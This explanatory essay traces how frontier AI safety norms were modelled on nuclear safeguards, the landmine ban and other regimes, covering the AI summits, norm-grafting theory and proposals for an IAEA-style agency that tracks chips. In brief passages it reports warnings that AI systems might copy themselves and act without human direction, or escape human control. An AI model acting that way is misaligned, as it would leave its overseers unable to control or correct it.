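# How advocates and governments modelled frontier AI safety norms on nuclear, biosecurity and aviation rules

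## What is frontier AI, and who tried to set international norms for it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 these were mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. That year AI companies, scientists, campaigners and several governments began to argue that countries should agree on common rules for these models, since a model built in one country can do harm in any other. They had few AI rules to build on, so they pointed to things that governments already regulate, chiefly nuclear material, dangerous pathogens, aircraft and medicines. International relations scholars call this norm grafting, which means winning acceptance for a new norm by attaching it to one that people already accept.

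Four summits set the schedule for this effort. The UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, on the safety of frontier AI. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, on the theme of "safe, innovative and inclusive AI". France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists its five topics as AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) translates the summit's motto as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all".

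### What counts as frontier AI

The UK government's introduction to its summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can handle a wide variety of tasks and that match or surpass the best existing models. Officials chose to focus on two dangers, misuse (for example, someone getting a model's help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems that do not act as people intend. They left bias, misinformation and the automation of jobs to other international bodies and to each country's own policy. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) kept nearly the same definition but added narrow systems, built for a single kind of task, that could do comparable harm.

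Under that definition the frontier moves, so a model that led the field in 2023 has long since fallen behind it, however much harm it can still do. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, researchers at Washington think tanks, distinguished two meanings of "frontier": models at the cutting edge, and models above some level of risk. They pointed out that the second group would eventually include many models far behind the state of the art, and they thought the first meaning was more workable for regulators.

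In *Frontier AI Regulation*, the best-known early proposal, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many of the precautions they proposed come before anyone knows what a new model can do, so a definition that required proof of danger would apply too late. They conceded that their wording was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

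Lawmakers who need a more precise definition have based it on computing power. California's SB 53 covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it measures danger only indirectly. Toner and Fist expected developers to find creative ways of counting, much as people in the US split up large payments to stay below the $10,000 at which banks must report them. They also expected that new methods might need less computation for the same result. Inspectors of uranium or aircraft have far less of this trouble, because they can at least agree on what they are inspecting.

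### Norms and the people who promote them

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies ought to behave, whether or not it is law. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, reported general agreement among scholars on defining a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Scholars cannot observe expectations directly, but they can observe how people justify their actions. Finnemore and Sikkink's example was the United States, which kept using landmines in South Korea but felt obliged to explain why. It would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against landmines. Similarly, if a company releases a powerful AI model untested and then makes excuses, those excuses are evidence that a norm of testing exists.

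Norms need someone to campaign for them, and a person, organisation or government that does so is called a norm entrepreneur. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, is the classic case. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, he helped to found what became the Red Cross, and he and his colleagues tried to persuade commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war. Finnemore and Sikkink found that most successful campaigns of this kind had committed entrepreneurs and an organisation from which they could work. The entrepreneurs either built this organisation for the purpose or used an existing one, whose other business tended to shape the norm. They usually also had to win over states.

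Finnemore and Sikkink observed that a norm rarely begins to spread by imitation until about a third of all states have adopted it, and that some states matter more than others. A landmine ban, for example, needed the support of countries that made or used landmines. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. That is only about one in seven of the world's states, but they include the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models. The New Delhi declaration of 2026 lists 90 countries, again including both. That is more than a third of the world's states, which would be enough by number alone, but endorsing a declaration is weak evidence that a state has adopted any particular norm.

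### Declarations, treaties and laws

At these summits, a declaration is a joint political statement by governments that creates no legal obligation. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that governments often choose the word to show that they are stating aspirations and do not mean to bind themselves. However, whether a declaration is binding depends on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. The UK and China's Joint Declaration of 1984 on Hong Kong is a treaty, and parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 may have become binding later, as customary law.

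A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that is governed by international law and intended to be legally binding. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first treaty on AI. The summit texts are not treaties. EU officials, for example, classed the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument" before the EU endorsed it.

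A national law binds companies directly, whereas a treaty binds the states that join it, which must then usually make their own rules if they want companies to change what they do. California's SB 53, though only a state law, also applies to companies directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the state's attorney general can enforce it with civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). By contrast, no one can take a government to court for ignoring the Bletchley Declaration, so a government that does so risks embarrassment at most.

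Declarations still have some use. Campaigners can quote them to ministers, and they can lead to institutions that outlast the meeting. Governments can also agree on them quickly. The UK held its summit five months after announcing it, and it is hard to imagine the United States and China agreeing on a binding AI treaty in that time.

### Who the advocates were

AI companies were among the most prominent groups trying to set international norms. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information and improving practice. At Bletchley, leading developers joined governments in a statement on testing models for safety. In Seoul, 16 organisations went further by promising not to develop highly advanced AI beyond human control if they could not mitigate the risks (The Korea Times, 2024). Companies do not often ask for rules on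 their own products, and some observers suspected that the established firms wanted to raise the cost of entry for newcomers.

The most prominent scientists warning about frontier AI were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They said that systems not far beyond those of 2023 might help people mount cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or might copy themselves and cause harm without human direction. Bengio later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that the Bletchley summit had commissioned. Other scientists disagreed, including Yann LeCun, also a Turing Award winner and then chief AI scientist at Meta, who attended the summit and thought AI was much less dangerous.

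Scientists and company staff also worked together. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, though the paper cautions that not all of them endorsed every claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued that self-regulation would not be enough, and that governments would need a process for setting safety standards, a requirement for developers to register and report, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licences.

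Campaign organisations tried to influence the public and officials. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Policy institutes worked less publicly. In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (2023), Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that Carnegie staff had helped to sketch the idea of an AI institute and had made the case for testing models before release. He had an interest in crediting his own organisation, and he made at least one error when he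 counted China among the governments that signed up to testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China.

UN officials wanted a process that included everyone. In 2023 the UN appointed an expert panel to advise Secretary-General António Guterres on AI governance. Guterres told the Seoul summit that governments and companies were still deploying AI systems with little oversight or accountability, and asked for global governance centred on human rights, according to China Daily.

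Only the last group, the host governments, could call other governments to a meeting and present them with a draft.

### Why the UK and South Korea took this on

Neither country is a leading military power or a leader in AI. Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. This weakness partly explains why they sought international norms. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) pointed out that only a few rich countries and companies can build frontier models, while the risks may fall on everyone. A country that doesn't lead in AI cannot make the technology safe on its own, and it has much to gain if the countries that can do so agree to some common expectations.

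The UK also stood to gain influence. The EU shapes the conduct of technology firms because they want access to its market. The UK, outside the EU since 2020, had no market of that size and would have to rely on convening others and setting an example. Chatham House saw an opening for it as a broker between the United States, China, the EU and the large technology companies. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he saw considerable advantages for Britain in leading on AI safety and no obvious downside. He particularly praised the decision to invite China. He also suggested that the summit had pushed Washington into publishing its most detailed AI policy on the eve of the event. The timing is consistent with that, although the White House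 had its own reasons to act.

South Korea was in a similar position, and its choices as host suggest that it also wanted the large say a host has over the agenda. At Seoul, innovation and inclusion joined safety as official goals, which suited a country with a large electronics industry. The chairman of Samsung Electronics, Lee Jae-yong, used the occasion to announce that the company would take part in the international effort. Finnemore and Sikkink describe this pattern, in which the organisation that gives a norm its platform also changes its content. France and India later did the same, and each moved the agenda further from the UK's original one.

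A government that sponsors a norm does not always keep supporting it. In 2025 the UK joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement, and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, read this as a turn away from safety and towards the priorities of the new American administration. The UK and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

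### The regimes they borrowed from

The advocates took most of their comparisons from four fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out nuclear safeguards, which consist of accounting and inspection, because material for making electricity can also be used in bombs. Biosecurity rules address the danger that a pathogen will escape from a laboratory or be released on purpose. Aviation rules exist because an aircraft approved by one country must fly safely over, and land in, many others. Medicines regulators ask for evidence before a drug goes on sale because patients cannot judge for themselves whether it works or what harm it may do.

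Each comparison came with a practical proposal, such as an inspectorate, grades of containment, a certificate that other countries would honour, or a regulator's approval before release. A proposal might get no further than a speech, or it might enter an agreed text, be taken up by an institution, or become law. Which comparisons changed what governments agreed to or did?

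## How do new international norms attach themselves to old ones?

The political scientist Richard Price developed the idea of grafting by studying banned weapons. He asked why governments had outlawed poison gas but kept using other weapons that were no less terrible. Part of his answer, according to Finnemore and Sikkink, was that people associated chemical weapons with poison, which older rules already prohibited. In *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), Price showed that campaigners against landmines had deliberately made a similar link.

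Amitav Acharya's *How Ideas Spread* (2004) defined grafting narrowly, as associating a new norm with an older one in the same issue area with similar requirements. Linking the norm against gas weapons to the one against poison easily fits this definition, but linking AI safety norms to aircraft rules does not, so most of the comparisons that advocates drew for frontier AI are grafts only in a looser sense. These advocates had to argue for a likeness that opponents of gas weapons could almost take for granted.

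### The campaign against landmines

In 1990 most armies regarded anti-personnel mines as ordinary equipment. A 1980 UN convention required them to record their minefields and restricted the use of mines near civilians, but did not ban the mines. Surgeons and aid workers in Afghanistan, Cambodia and elsewhere treated the people who later stepped on them. In 1992 six organisations from Europe and the United States founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They gathered casualty figures and photographs, and turned a technical question for soldiers into a humanitarian one.

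The campaigners then tied a ban to rules that governments already accepted, most importantly the protection of civilians. The laws of war require armies to distinguish between soldiers and everyone else, and a mine cannot do that. It may also lie in a field for decades after the war. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) still makes this argument, describing weapons that "kill and wound people indiscriminately" and stay dangerous until someone finds and destroys them. Ministers already agreed that civilians deserve protection, so the campaigners only had to persuade them that the rule covered mines too.

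Campaigners also drew on the stigma attached to other weapons by calling mines a weapon of mass destruction in slow motion, which grouped them with gas and nuclear bombs. Governments had begun signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, so a total ban on a whole class of weapon had a recent precedent and was hard to dismiss as unrealistic. The preamble to the mine treaty bases the ban on the distinction between civilians and combatants and on the older rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

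Campaigners then shifted the burden of proof to governments. At first, anyone who proposed a ban had to show that armies could do without a useful weapon. Once governments had conceded that mines killed civilians indiscriminately, campaigners could ask them in public what military gain justified this. Price compared this approach to the method of Socrates, who questioned people until their own answers committed them. Many governments had no good answer ready. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts, which found that mines had been of limited military use. That year fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. After that it was difficult to dismiss the campaigners as ignorant of war.

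This pressure changed American policy on landmines even though the United States never joined the treaty. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver* traces that policy over 25 years and finds that successive administrations, hoping to soften criticism, gradually accepted the campaigners' way of describing the problem. They then had to look for alternatives to mines and adjust military doctrine and purchasing. In 2014 the Obama administration announced that it would follow almost all of the ban, with an exception for Korea.

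Private organisations did most to attach the ban on landmines to older norms, but they needed a government to call a meeting. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other diplomats by inviting them back to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a ban. This took the matter out of the UN forum in Geneva, where a single government could block agreement. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, about 60 states supported a ban by May 1997. They write that others probably joined because France and Britain, which both made mines, and South Africa under Nelson Mandela had decided to support it. In December 122 countries signed.

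### From persuasion to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink placed campaigns like this within the life cycle of a norm. A norm emerges when its advocates persuade some governments to adopt it. If enough do, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades, as other governments quickly adopt it, often without pressure from their own citizens. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop discussing whether to comply, just as few governments today debate whether women should vote.

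Votes for women are also Finnemore and Sikkink's best-documented example. The campaign began in 1848, when American activists met at Seneca Falls in New York, and took until 1930 to win over twenty states. Before then, no country had granted women the vote without strong pressure from organisations at home. Some 48 countries followed in the next twenty years, including some that had faced no such pressure. Governments' reasons for adopting the norm also changed, which matters more than the faster pace. Before the tipping point a government has to be convinced, but afterwards it may simply want to look like a respectable member of the group. Finnemore and Sikkink list legitimacy, conformity and esteem as the motives for going along. They expect governments that feel insecure about their standing to be the keenest adopters, which fits what Britain and South Korea stood to gain from hosting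 AI summits.

Most norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or can predict when they will. They argue that a norm usually has to become part of specific international rules or organisations before it tips, although women's suffrage did not. Their reason is that this step makes clear what counts as a violation and who should respond to one.

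In "International Norm Dynamics and Political Change", Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink call the closeness between a new norm and an old one adjacency, and they stress that campaigners have to construct it. Opponents of female genital cutting made little progress while they called the practice "female circumcision", since many people approve of circumcising boys. They gained many more supporters when they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women, which brought a different older norm to mind. An advocate who compares an AI model to a pathogen and an opponent who compares it to a printing press are likewise arguing over which older norms should apply to it.

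Scholars disagree about how much a norm's substance affects whether it spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research by Margaret Keck and Sikkink, who argued that campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and when the chain from cause to injury is short. For instance, the same activists who won votes for women failed to spread temperance. Norms against smoking grew stronger once people learned how second-hand smoke harmed bystanders. Price was more sceptical, arguing that horror alone cannot explain why gas was banned when most other weapons were not. The landmine campaign had both pitiable victims and very capable campaigners, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

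### What the receiving side does

Acharya thought this literature paid too much attention to the people exporting norms. His cases come from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), but he began with the region's earlier rulers, who borrowed Hindu ideas about kingship to raise their own authority while keeping their older beliefs. He called this process localization, in which local actors choose a foreign idea, drop the parts that do not fit, and join the rest to what they already believe. He expected it where the old norms are strong but seem inadequate for a new problem, where respected insiders take up the idea, and where borrowing it would raise the standing of local institutions.

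His example of a norm that spread successfully began in Europe. During the Cold War, a commission led by Olof Palme of Sweden proposed "common security", the idea that rivals should seek safety together through openness and arms control. From 1986, the Soviet Union, Canada and Australia each suggested a body for the Asia-Pacific based on the European conference that had put such ideas into practice. ASEAN governments disliked these proposals because they came from outsiders and involved binding obligations and intrusive verification, whereas ASEAN preferred informal consultation and did not interfere in its members' affairs.

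A network of Southeast Asian think tanks then reworked the proposal with Western counterparts. They renamed it "cooperative security", kept the principle of including everyone, and dropped the legalistic measures and the European link between security and human rights. The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 and brought together the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The forum's members build confidence through voluntary steps that nobody inspects, and it had no secretariat when Acharya wrote.

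After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, proposed that ASEAN members comment openly on one another's domestic problems when these affected their neighbours. He called this "flexible engagement". Western governments favoured something like it, and the crisis had given everyone a reason to reform. But the proposal conflicted with non-interference, the norm that ASEAN members valued most and that Singapore's foreign minister credited with keeping the peace among them. Other governments also saw Pitsuwan as promoting Western ideas, and in July 1998 he dropped the phrase. ASEAN did create a process for monitoring its members' economies, but described it as "informal, simple and based on peer review".

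Acharya uses the two cases to argue against the view that norms merely follow power. The United States at first opposed the security forum and came to support it after ASEAN had reshaped it, while the idea that suited Western governments made almost no progress. Two cases from one region are limited evidence, but they give some reason to look closely at what a borrower leaves out. ASEAN kept the European language of cooperation but dropped the inspections, the part that could have revealed a government breaking its word.

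### Who does the work?

In Price's account, and mostly in Finnemore and Sikkink's, campaigners who work across borders attach new norms to old ones, and governments respond. Acharya says that outsiders usually do this grafting, and that it is only a beginning because local people decide what the norm will mean once it arrives. He also objects to treating people who resist a new norm as backward or immoral, which he thinks comes naturally to scholars who study campaigns they admire.

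Finnemore and Sikkink's account is closer to Acharya's than it looks. They say that international norms work through domestic politics, and the think tanks Acharya studied behaved much like norm entrepreneurs. Part of the difference comes from the choice of cases. A ban on a cruel weapon leaves less room for local variation than a design for regional diplomacy does. Rules for AI are closer to the diplomacy, because there are many ways to test a model, and a government that agrees to testing in principle must still decide who does it, when, and what happens if the model fails.

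Neither account easily explains the role of the AI companies. Mine manufacturers did not found the landmine campaign, and Finnemore and Sikkink explain most norm entrepreneurs by empathy, altruism or belief in an idea. The AI companies may have believed in the comparisons they proposed, but they also had products to sell and knew more about the technology than the officials they were talking to. Grafts they propose therefore need a closer look at which parts of the precedent they promote and which they leave out.

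### How grafts fail

An opponent can dispute the likeness between a new norm and an old one, as critics of AI alarm have done with the nuclear comparison, or can attach the same practice to a rival norm. In Kenya in the 1930s, campaigners against female circumcision lost because nationalists had made the practice part of the country's identity. Acharya, who takes this example from Keck and Sikkink, contrasts it with the campaign against foot-binding in China, where foreign campaigners shared local reformers' existing aim of improving the status of women.

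A graft can also carry over the old norm's weaknesses. The ASEAN Regional Forum took on ASEAN's habit of consultation, but also its reluctance to inspect or criticise. An AI agency modelled on nuclear inspection might face a similar problem to the original, since several nuclear-armed states never joined the treaty on which most inspections rest.

States can abandon a norm even after it has been successfully grafted onto an older one. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine treaty, Poland last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Ukraine remains a member but says it has suspended the treaty during its war with Russia, a step that Landmine Monitor (2025) calls unlawful. Mines and explosives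 left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) describes how its western neighbours joined one after another, then began to reconsider after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finnemore and Sikkink correctly observed that the norm cascaded without the United States. But a cascade measures how many governments join, and five of these neighbours left because of what Russia might do outside the treaty. A major power's absence would matter sooner for frontier AI, because a few countries build nearly all the models. The five governments did justify leaving on security grounds, though, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test suggests that they still recognise the norm.

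Most successful campaigns have also had visible victims. Campaigners against mines could introduce a minister to a child who had lost a leg, and the cause of the injury was not in doubt. Those who warn about frontier AI mostly describe harms that have not happened yet, through chains of events that experts dispute. Their warnings may still be right, but they lack the most effective tool that Price's campaigners had. This may explain why they turned to nuclear war and pandemics, which people can already picture.

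### Autonomous weapons, a harder case

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, repeated the landmine method under worse conditions. A coalition that included veterans of the landmine campaign launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in 2013. Like the landmine campaign, it attached its demand to the protection of civilians. It also pointed to a 1995 protocol in which governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle.

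Governments began to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, in the same UN forum that Canada had bypassed over mines. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of them binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, far more than the third of states that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with tipping. But the resolution committed them to little beyond further talks. Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reported that states were again discussing the weapons in Geneva in the autumn of 2026.

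Campaigners against autonomous weapons appealed to the norm of protecting civilians, but their opponents could appeal to it too. No one could argue that a buried mine protects civilians, but in 2018 the United States told the Geneva meetings that greater autonomy might reduce civilian harm by making attacks more accurate. If that is right, the duty to protect civilians is a reason to build such weapons. The burden of proof therefore never shifted to the weapons' defenders as it had with mines. The campaign also had no victims to present when it began, and it had trouble defining what it wanted to ban, since autonomy is a matter of degree and many existing air-defence systems have some.

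The protocol on blinding lasers shows that governments will sometimes ban a weapon before it has victims. But these lasers were a narrow category that was easy to describe, and few armies depended on them. Frontier AI is more like autonomous weapons, because its boundaries are vague, powerful governments want it, and its defenders can appeal to safety and health as easily as its critics can.

### Telling a graft from a resemblance

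Two rules can look alike without either having come from the other. People in almost any dangerous trade test things before they release them, so a rule that developers must test AI models could come from medicines law, aircraft certification, ordinary software practice, or no precedent at all. To show that a rule's proponents attached it to an older one, a researcher needs evidence that they named the precedent, that their design matches it, and that the timing fits.

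A minister who mentions nuclear weapons in a speech may have no plan to copy anything, so matching a precedent's design is a harder test than naming it. The match should lie in details that people would be unlikely to arrive at separately, such as an unusual grading scheme or division of duties. The proponents must also have made the comparison before they settled the design. If they made it afterwards, they were probably explaining or advertising a decision they had already made.

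The ban on cluster munitions is a clear example of a new norm attaching itself to an old one. The demining charity MAG says that the mine treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997, inspired it. Governments agreed on the cluster munitions treaty in 2008. Like the mine treaty, it combines a complete ban with duties to destroy stocks, clear land and help victims.

The test will miss some real borrowing, because people sometimes have reasons to hide it. The think tanks Acharya describes presented foreign proposals as a local initiative. He also cites Soviet defence reformers who adopted a Western idea about purely defensive forces and justified it by reviving a defensive tradition from Soviet history. A Chinese or American official who learned from the other country's AI rules might well keep quiet about it. Where nobody names a source, borrowing is unproven but may still have happened.

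How far a borrowing got is a separate matter. Its traction can reach four steps, and the cases above supply an example of each.

| Step | What shows that a borrowing reached it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced in speeches | Officials or campaigners argue for it in public | Pitsuwan's "flexible engagement", 1998 |
| Written into an agreed text | Governments adopt wording that reflects it | The guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 |
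| Built into an institution | A body exists whose tasks or methods follow it | The ASEAN Regional Forum, 1994 |
| Made enforceable | Someone can impose a penalty for breaking it | The mine treaty, whose members must punish violations under their own law |

A borrowed norm need not go through the steps in order, since a legislature can make a rule enforceable even if no summit ever discussed it. It is also easy to overestimate how far a norm has advanced. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that 124 states had "ratified" the mine treaty in December 1997, but 122 states signed it that month, and it did not come into force until March 1999.

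## Could AI be overseen the way nuclear material is?

Advocates who believed that AI might be as dangerous as nuclear war had an obvious model for overseeing it in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, sends inspectors to power stations, fuel plants and laboratories.

### The proposals of 2023

The best-known version came from three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. In a post published on 22 May 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*, they expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. This international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily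 at first, and individual countries could then require it.

The three were vague about what the inspectors would measure, though they thought tracking computing power and energy use would help a great deal. They wanted to exempt smaller models, including open-source ones, from licences and audits. They did not say what countries without advanced AI projects would get in return for supporting the authority, although the nuclear agreements had depended on such an exchange.

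Eight days later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that a long list of remedies would have diluted the message. Leaving them out also let people who disagreed about remedies sign. But the statement compares only the size of the dangers, so someone could agree with it and still think the IAEA a poor model for overseeing AI.

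On 12 June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. Afina and Lewis (2023) objected within weeks in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, and their objections remain persuasive. The expert panel that Guterres then appointed reported in September 2024. It did not recommend creating an agency yet, but thought one might become necessary if the risks grew.

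### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

Safeguards begin when a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where, and supplies the design of each facility. The operators then keep accounts. They divide a plant into areas, record everything that enters or leaves each one, and periodically stop to measure what is there. Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should then hold 90 kg. If the operator finds only 89.2 kg, the other 0.8 kg is "material unaccounted for". Some discrepancy is normal, because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes, so the IAEA has to judge whether the gap is too big for these causes to explain.

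Inspectors also check a plant's records against what is actually there. They count and weigh items, measure the radiation from a sample of them, and leave cameras and seals that show any tampering. They wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few particles of dust can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner declared. Afina and Lewis stress that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials, and that those materials give off signatures that instruments can measure.

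The IAEA bases how closely it inspects on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material has not been in a reactor, since a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. Ordinary reactor fuel would need further enrichment, so the threshold rises to 75 kg of uranium-235 and the deadline to a year.

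Accounting alone cannot meet these targets everywhere. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The cameras and seals have to compensate for this error.

Until the 1990s, inspectors mainly checked what states had declared. Iraq exploited this by running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol. States that accept it report on a wider range of activities and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Afina and Lewis, who otherwise criticise the comparison with AI, call safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq. They credit the IAEA with discovering several later violations and helping to reverse most of them, North Korea being the exception.

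The IAEA has little power to punish anyone. Under the current text of its statute (2026), it reports to the UN General Assembly every year and to the Security Council when appropriate. Any of the Council's five permanent members can then veto a penalty.

### The bargain, and the plan that failed

Most inspections rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep them for the time being. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In exchange, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many governments have complained that the five kept their side of the bargain poorly, and critics of AI licensing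 have similarly complained of unequal treatment. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections of some civilian facilities, but only voluntarily. The IAEA spends most of its effort checking that countries without nuclear weapons do not acquire them. This makes it an awkward model for AI, because an AI agency would have to start with the countries that already have frontier AI, the United States and China, and both are among the five states that the IAEA inspects little.

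The United States had earlier proposed something much more ambitious. In 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the American government that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would always have to guess the intentions behind legal activities. The committee proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any national mine or enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations. He added penalties that no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

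The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. It abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on the plan in December 1946, and the plan got no further. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Scholars give somewhat different reasons for the plan's failure, and those reasons matter to people who now want to control AI. Hatz (2025) sets out two of the main accounts in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They conclude that a country will not accept an AI agreement that locks in its rival's lead. They think the NPT became possible only once each superpower could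 destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If they are right, a strict AI agreement may have to wait until the United States and China feel similarly vulnerable.

### Chips in place of uranium

Inspectors cannot weigh software as they can nuclear material, so the more careful proposals concentrate on hardware. Companies train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, which someone has to make, ship, house and power. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 work Hatz summarises, argue that because chips are physical, governments can control them in ways they cannot control data or algorithms. As of 2025, one company, TSMC in Taiwan, made most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply.

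Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, calls these supply chains much easier to monitor than nuclear ones in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He points out that there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. An AI agency would need access to enough of the chip supply chain to know where the biggest data centres are. Its inspectors would check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody was carrying away a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the finished model. They would also audit the largest systems against agreed standards. The agency would also need credibility, which Brundage thinks could come from an international staff focused on establishing facts.

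Each part of nuclear safeguards would then have a rough counterpart.

| Part of safeguards | For nuclear material | For AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States list their material and facilities | States or companies list their data centres and chips |
| Accounting | Operators balance receipts, shipments and stocks | A register follows each chip from the factory to its owner |
| Inspection | Inspectors measure samples, check seals and take swabs | Inspectors check serial numbers and records of what the chips computed |
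| Alarm level | Enough material for one bomb | Enough chips for a training run above an agreed size |

Checking what the chips computed is the hardest of these. Yonadav Shavit, then a Harvard researcher, outlined a method in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they were training, and developers would keep a record of the whole run. An inspector could sample chips and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched the record. A developer would not have to publish the model, but somebody would have to build the fingerprinting feature into the chips and keep track of nearly all of them.

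Mauricio Baker studied how states verified nuclear arms control and was fairly hopeful about AI treaties. According to Hatz, Baker thinks verifying them could become no harder than what nuclear inspectors have managed before. This depends on inspectors focusing on things they can verify, such as chips, and on someone developing the methods in advance.

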